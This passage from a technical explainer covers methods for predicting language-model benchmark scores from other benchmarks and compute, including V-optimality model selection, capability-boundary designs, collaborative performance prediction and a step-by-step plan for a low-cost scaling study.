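|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.00 | 0.47 | 15% | 52% |

The best models with 13 billion parameters have nearly reached the ceiling on MATH level 5 but remain far from it on MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues conclude that post-training hasn't removed the advantage of larger base models on tests that rely on knowledge.

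In logits, the late effect of size is larger on MATH level 5 than on MMLU-Pro, but the ceiling hides most of it in raw scores. One more unit of log size raises the boundary from 94% to 97% on MATH level 5 and from 52% to 63% on MMLU-Pro. A researcher who looked only at raw scores could wrongly conclude that size had stopped mattering for mathematics.

The estimates of 94% and 52% describe the top 2% of models at the latest date in the data, where a smooth trend is least certain. Even so, the change on MATH level 5 is too large to ignore. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the boundary fitted to all the leaderboard periods together gives only 54% at that compute.

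### Higher capability, new recipes and later dates

Forecasts for future models usually combine three kinds of extrapolation, and the evidence for each is different.

Extrapolation to higher capability has the best support, provided that the predictors and the target still have room to improve. The preregistered curves worked for Llama-3.1-405B, which used far more compute than the models in the original range. It came out only two months after the curves, and its developer had made several of the models used to fit them, so the test mostly isolated the effect of higher capability. Adding harder benchmarks to a latent scale can extend the range further, but only after some models have begun to succeed at them.

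How well predictions carry over to new training recipes depends on whether they are based on benchmark scores or compute. Relations between benchmark scores stayed fairly stable in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's test on newer models, at least for typical scores. Relations between compute and scores have been much less stable. Ho and colleagues estimate that better training methods add about 0.3 units of capability per year at fixed compute, more than half of the total rate of progress. The estimate is rough, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5, because it relies on the slopes of three Llama families. Even at the low end of that range, a compute-based curve fitted to old recipes would increasingly underestimate newer models.

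Extrapolation to later dates has the weakest support, because it assumes that compute and training methods will continue to improve at the same combined rate. This assumption may cause little error over a few months. If no new break occurs, Epoch AI's reasoning line reaches 170 points on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176.

Over several years, another break in the trend could change a forecast by more than the uncertainty in the fitted slope. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their rate of 0.55 units per year from October 2025 to October 2028, which gives a gain of 1.65 units. Their 95% interval for the rate implies a gain between 1.35 and 2.0 units. If progress returned to the rate they estimate for the period before April 2024, the gain would be 1.1 units.

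## Choosing benchmarks and models for a low-cost study

An observational study needs no training runs, but it still costs money. Leaderboards often provide the predictor scores for free, but a new target task has no published results, so researchers have to run it on every model in the fit. In *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that testing a single model on some benchmarks takes more than $10,000 and 4,000 GPU hours. At $10,000 per model, running such a benchmark would cost $470,000 for the 47 models in Ruan and colleagues' default training set, or $120,000 for 12 models.

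### Selecting models by V-optimality

To decide which models to run, Ruan and colleagues use V-optimality, a criterion from the statistics of experimental design. It measures how strongly noise in the target scores would affect the predictions. For a subset M of the candidate models, the quantity to minimise is

Tr(SᵀS (S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹)

S has a row for each candidate model and a column for each capability score (in earlier sections, each model had a column). S_M contains only the rows for the chosen models. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

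The formula comes from linear regression. If every target score contains independent noise with variance s², the fitted weights have covariance s²(S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹, and the prediction for a model with capability scores x has variance s² · xᵀ(S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹x. Adding up these variances over all the candidates gives s² times the trace. The target scores don't appear in the formula, so a researcher can choose the models before running the task on any of them.

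With one capability, the trace is the sum of squared capabilities over all candidates divided by the sum over the chosen models. For example, if five candidates have capabilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the sum over all candidates is 10.

| Models chosen | Sum of their squares | Criterion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 2 | 5 |
| −2 and 2 | 8 | 1.25 |
| All five | 10 | 1 |

Fitting a line to the two extreme models works almost as well as fitting it to all five, because noise changes the slope less when the points are far apart. If noise shifts one of two scores by 3 points, the slope changes by 1.5 points per unit of capability when the models are 2 units apart, but by only 0.75 when they are 4 units apart.

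With several capabilities, the chosen models must also differ in more than one way. Suppose four models have the capability scores (−2, 0), (2, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1). The first two are furthest apart, but they provide no information about the second capability, so S_MᵀS_M has no inverse and the criterion is infinite. Choosing (2, 0) and (0, 1) instead gives a criterion of 4. A good subset therefore tends to include specialised models, such as those trained on code.

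The published formula omits the intercept α, and this matters in very small studies. In the five-model example, it gives the models at 1 and 2 a better value (2) than those at −1 and 1 (5), even though a line through two neighbouring points predicts the other end of the range poorly. Adding a column of ones to S accounts for the intercept and changes the values to 45 for the models at 1 and 2, 7.5 for −1 and 1, and 3.75 for the extremes.

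### What extreme models can hide

V-optimality assumes a straight line, but the actual link function is a sigmoid. Models with very low or very high capability may fall on its flat ends, where very different curves give nearly the same scores. The next table compares two curves as functions of a single capability x.

| Curve | Score at −2 | Score at 0 | Score at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ(3x) | 0.2% | 50% | 99.8% |
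| σ(3x + 1.5) | 1.1% | 82% | 99.9% |

Researchers who tested only the weakest and strongest models could hardly tell these curves apart, though the curves differ by 32 points in the middle. They also couldn't tell whether the true curve was a sigmoid. Including a few models of middling ability guards against both problems.

The criterion also tends to select unusual model families, because they lie at the edges of the capability space, where they have a large influence on the fit. If such a family's training recipe puts it off the curve that other families follow, two or three of its models can distort the whole fit.

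### The 2024 test and its recommended models

Ruan and colleagues chose sets of models by including or excluding whole families, because they thought researchers would find such sets easier to interpret and adopt. This also made an exhaustive search practical, since 21 families give only about 2 million combinations, compared with about 52 billion ways to pick 12 models from 47.

Ruan et al. tested the selection method on their GSM8K experiment, with plain prompting, chain-of-thought and self-consistency. Predictions fitted to 12 of the 47 training models were nearly as accurate on the stronger held-out models as predictions fitted to all 47, and the curves changed little once the subset had more than eight models. Random subsets did much worse, even with 16 models, but the plotted ones all came from one fixed seed, so they don't show how much a luckier draw would have helped. All three tasks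 used GSM8K, so the test doesn't establish that 12 models are enough for other targets.

The paper also recommends sets of models for future studies of post-training methods, chosen from the full collection with Llama-2 always included.

| Budget | Recommended models (2024) |
|---|---|
| 8 models | Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B; Mixtral 8x7B; Phi-1.5 and Phi-2; MPT 7B and 30B |
| 12 models | Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B; Llama-3 8B and 70B; DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, 6.7B and 33B; Falcon 1B, 7B, 40B and 180B |
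| 12 models, none much above 7B | Llama-2 7B; Llama 7B; Qwen 7B; DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and 6.7B; Phi-1.5 and Phi-2; MPT 7B; Gemma 2B and 7B; Falcon 1B and 7B |

Both recommended sets of 12 models differ from the set that passed the test. They include models trained with more compute than Llama-2 7B, which was the upper limit for the tested set.

The second set is also much cheaper to run, because its models have about 57 billion parameters in total, compared with about 437 billion in the first set. Falcon 180B accounts for 41% of the first set's total. On a hard task, however, the small models in the second set may all score near zero, and their scores then wouldn't show where the curve rises.

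Half of the models in the first set are also missing a score in the published benchmark table. The four Falcon models have no HumanEval score, and the two Llama-3 models have no ARC-C score. PCA imputation fills these gaps, so these models' positions in the capability space are partly estimates. Anyone using them should run the missing benchmarks first.

As of October 2026, the lists are mainly useful as examples, because every model on them dates from before May 2024. To update them, a researcher would collect predictor scores for newer families, recalculate the capability scores and repeat the search. Ruan and colleagues provide code for this and note that the search could limit total inference compute instead of the number of models. They always included Llama-2 because it was the most widely used family at the time. A new study needs it only to express results in Llama-2-equivalent compute.

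A researcher can also adapt the criterion to the models whose scores they most want to predict. For a study of how a task scales, these would usually be the strongest models with public predictor scores. Their capability scores replace those of the candidates in SᵀS, while S_M still contains the models to run.

### A balanced design for capability boundaries

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* adapts the same idea to capability boundaries, the 98th percentile of scores at each level of training compute. The design uses the sigmoid's shape and measures the budget in parameters, so running a 70B model uses ten times as much of it as a 7B model.

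The boundary is y₀ + L · σ(a + bz), where z is the logarithm of compute. The vector j(z) describes how much the boundary at z would move if each of its four parameters changed slightly:

j(z) = (1, σ, Lσ(1 − σ), Lσ(1 − σ)z)

On the flat parts of the curve, σ(1 − σ) is close to zero, so models there provide little information about a and b. For a set of chosen models with log compute zᵢ, the uncertainty of the boundary at z is approximately proportional to

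v(z) = j(z)ᵀ (Σ j(zᵢ)j(zᵢ)ᵀ)⁻¹ j(z)

The design divides the range of compute into bins, averages v over their midpoints, and looks for a set of models that makes

−(average v) + λ · Σ log(n + ε)

as large as possible. Here n is the number of chosen models in a bin, ε is a small constant, and λ sets the importance of balance. The logarithm rewards models in sparse bins. Going from one model to two adds about 0.69 to the sum, while going from 20 to 21 adds only 0.05. Balance therefore protects against a set that consists only of extremes.

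An algorithm starts with a few anchor models, two at the ends of the compute range and up to two near the middle of the curve. It then repeatedly adds the model with the largest gain per parameter until the budget runs out. Since this gain depends on the curve, the algorithm needs a rough first fit before it can choose the remaining models.

The researchers fitted boundaries to the selected models from one period and tested them on models from the next. The error fell quickly as the evaluation budget grew, then levelled off between 20% and 50% of the budget needed to evaluate every model. On GPQA and MUSR, 5% was enough to produce nearly the same boundary as evaluating them all.

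These percentages are shares of total parameters and may cover a much larger share of the models. For example, if a collection had 90 models with 1 billion parameters and ten with 70 billion, 20% of the total parameters would cover one large model and 88 small ones. The text also includes no comparison with random subsets that have the same total parameters. The savings may therefore come partly from having thousands of models to estimate a four-parameter curve, rather than from the design.

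The balanced design is best suited to large leaderboards. A study with 12 models would have an average of 0.24 models above the 98th percentile, far too few to estimate that percentile. A small study should instead estimate the expected score, as the ordinary observational method does.

### Choosing the predictor benchmarks

Good predictors cover the skills that the target task requires. A task in several languages needs a multilingual predictor. A programming task should preferably have two programming benchmarks as predictors, so that the quirks of one test aren't mistaken for programming ability.

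The predictors also need to distinguish between the models in the study. HellaSwag is useful for weak models but much less so for strong ones. From Llama-2 70B to Llama-3 70B, the HellaSwag score rises by 0.7 points and the MMLU score by 9.4.

Most of the original predictors now leave the best models little room to improve. Six of the eight came from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* found all six saturated by the third of the four periods it examined. By then, more compute brought little or no gain in the best scores, except on MMLU. A study of recent models should replace most of these benchmarks, though they can still be useful for small or old models.

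Scores must also come from the same test procedure. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that published scores for the same model on the same task typically differed by up to 10 percentage points, because prompts, model versions and the number of questions varied. In the three-benchmark PCA example near the start, a 10-point change in MMLU moves PC-1 by 5.4 points, a fifth of the distance between Llama-2 7B and Llama-2 70B.

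Ruan and colleagues made scores more comparable by taking most of them from one leaderboard and running any missing tests with the same software and settings. For closed models, they had to use the developers' own figures on every benchmark except HumanEval. When only mixed sources are available, treating each setting as a separate benchmark helps. For example, Zhang, Liu and colleagues' table has separate columns for HellaSwag with zero and ten worked examples in the prompt.

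Finally, the predictors must exclude benchmarks that nearly duplicate the target, as GSM8K was excluded for the arithmetic tasks. Predictors can also duplicate each other. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues left out one task at a time, tasks that test similar abilities had similar effects on the predictions. GSM8K, MATH, ARC and HumanEval formed one such group. On a tight budget, dropping one benchmark from a group should hurt the predictions less than dropping the only test of a skill.

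### Predicting from a table with gaps

Ruan and colleagues could rely on PCA imputation because their table was nearly complete. Zhang, Liu and colleagues designed collaborative performance prediction for tables with far more missing entries. Their method borrows from recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict how a person will rate a film.

The simplest version, matrix factorisation, gives each model and each task a vector of numbers and multiplies the two to predict a score, much as the PCA formula does with capability scores and weights. An algorithm adjusts the vectors to fit only the known scores, so missing scores don't need to be filled in first. A more flexible version replaces the product with a neural network, which can also use information such as a model's size and family or the ability a task tests.

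The researchers collected scores for 72 models on 29 tasks, but 44% of the model-task pairs had no score. They hid 5% of the known scores at random and predicted them from the rest.

| Method | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 9.5 |
| Neural network | 8.9 |
| Neural network with descriptions | 7.9 |
| Descriptions only | 8.6 |

Part of this error is probably unavoidable because published scores for the same model disagree so much. The method may also have overfitted, since with ten numbers per vector, matrix factorisation has to estimate 1,010 numbers from about 1,110 known scores. BenchPress, the later method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested on new releases, uses only two numbers per vector. Its median error was lower than these averages, even though a larger share of its table was missing, but a median can't be compared directly with an average.

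Hiding more scores made the predictions worse, especially once more than about 60% of the table was missing. The gaps in real tables aren't random. Llama models have results on many tasks and the older Gopher models on few. Predictions for rarely tested models rest on less evidence, so they may be less accurate than the average error suggests.

In a test closer to practical use, Zhang, Liu and colleagues predicted the scores of 12 mostly large models, first using none of each model's own scores and then using two chosen at random. The two scores reduced the squared error for eight models and increased it for four. For Llama-3 70B, the typical error fell from 24 points to 13, but for Gemma 7B it rose from 22 to 32. Three of the four models whose error increased had been the easiest to predict without their own scores. A broader set of predictors is therefore safer than two arbitrary scores.

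The method's advantage over ordinary scaling laws also depended on those scores. Without them, a scaling curve based on model size had a lower squared error than the method did, though the curve's predictions clustered around 50%.

The experiment on new tasks is the most relevant to a small study. The table gives the typical error in percentage points when the researchers had no results on the task and when they had results from two models. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about short texts.

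| New task | No results | Results from two models |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 15 | 13 |
| HellaSwag | 18 | 16 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 27 | 9 |
| HumanEval | 35 | 28 |

Two runs helped on every task, but a 28-point error on HumanEval is too large for most purposes. Filling gaps is a reasonable way to complete a few predictor scores but a poor substitute for running the target task on a well-chosen set of models.

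### A procedure for a small study

The following plan uses about 16 models, 12 for the fit and four for the test.

1. Define the target. Fix the prompts, scoring rule and scaffold, and decide whether the study concerns base or post-trained models. Run the task on one weak, one middling and one strong model. If all three score near the floor or the ceiling, change the range of models or the task.
2. Choose six to eight predictor benchmarks that cover the relevant skills and still separate the candidate models. Remove near-duplicates of the target.
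3. Collect the predictor scores for as many models as possible, using one test procedure. Run missing benchmarks where that is affordable, and mark every score that remains an estimate.
4. Choose the holdout before running the target task on any more models. Include models stronger than any in the fit and at least one whole family that the fit leaves out. Keep the pilot models out of the holdout, since their results are already known.
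5. Calculate the capability scores without the holdout. All the other models with predictor scores can contribute to the PCA, even if they never take the target task.
6. Select the 12 models for the fit by V-optimality, with a column of ones for the intercept. Make sure that two or three are likely to score in the middle of the range, and count the pilot models towards the 12.
7. Run the target task on these models and fit the sigmoid with one, two and three components. Choose between the versions by leaving out one family at a time within the 12, without consulting the holdout.
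8. Predict the holdout scores, then run the target task on those models. Make the same predictions from training compute, where it is known, and from the single most similar predictor benchmark.
9. Report the error for each model and family as well as the average, and the number of models in the fit that scored clearly above the floor.
10. Publish the model versions, test settings, scores, PCA weights and fitted formula, with a date, so that others can test the curve on models that come out later.
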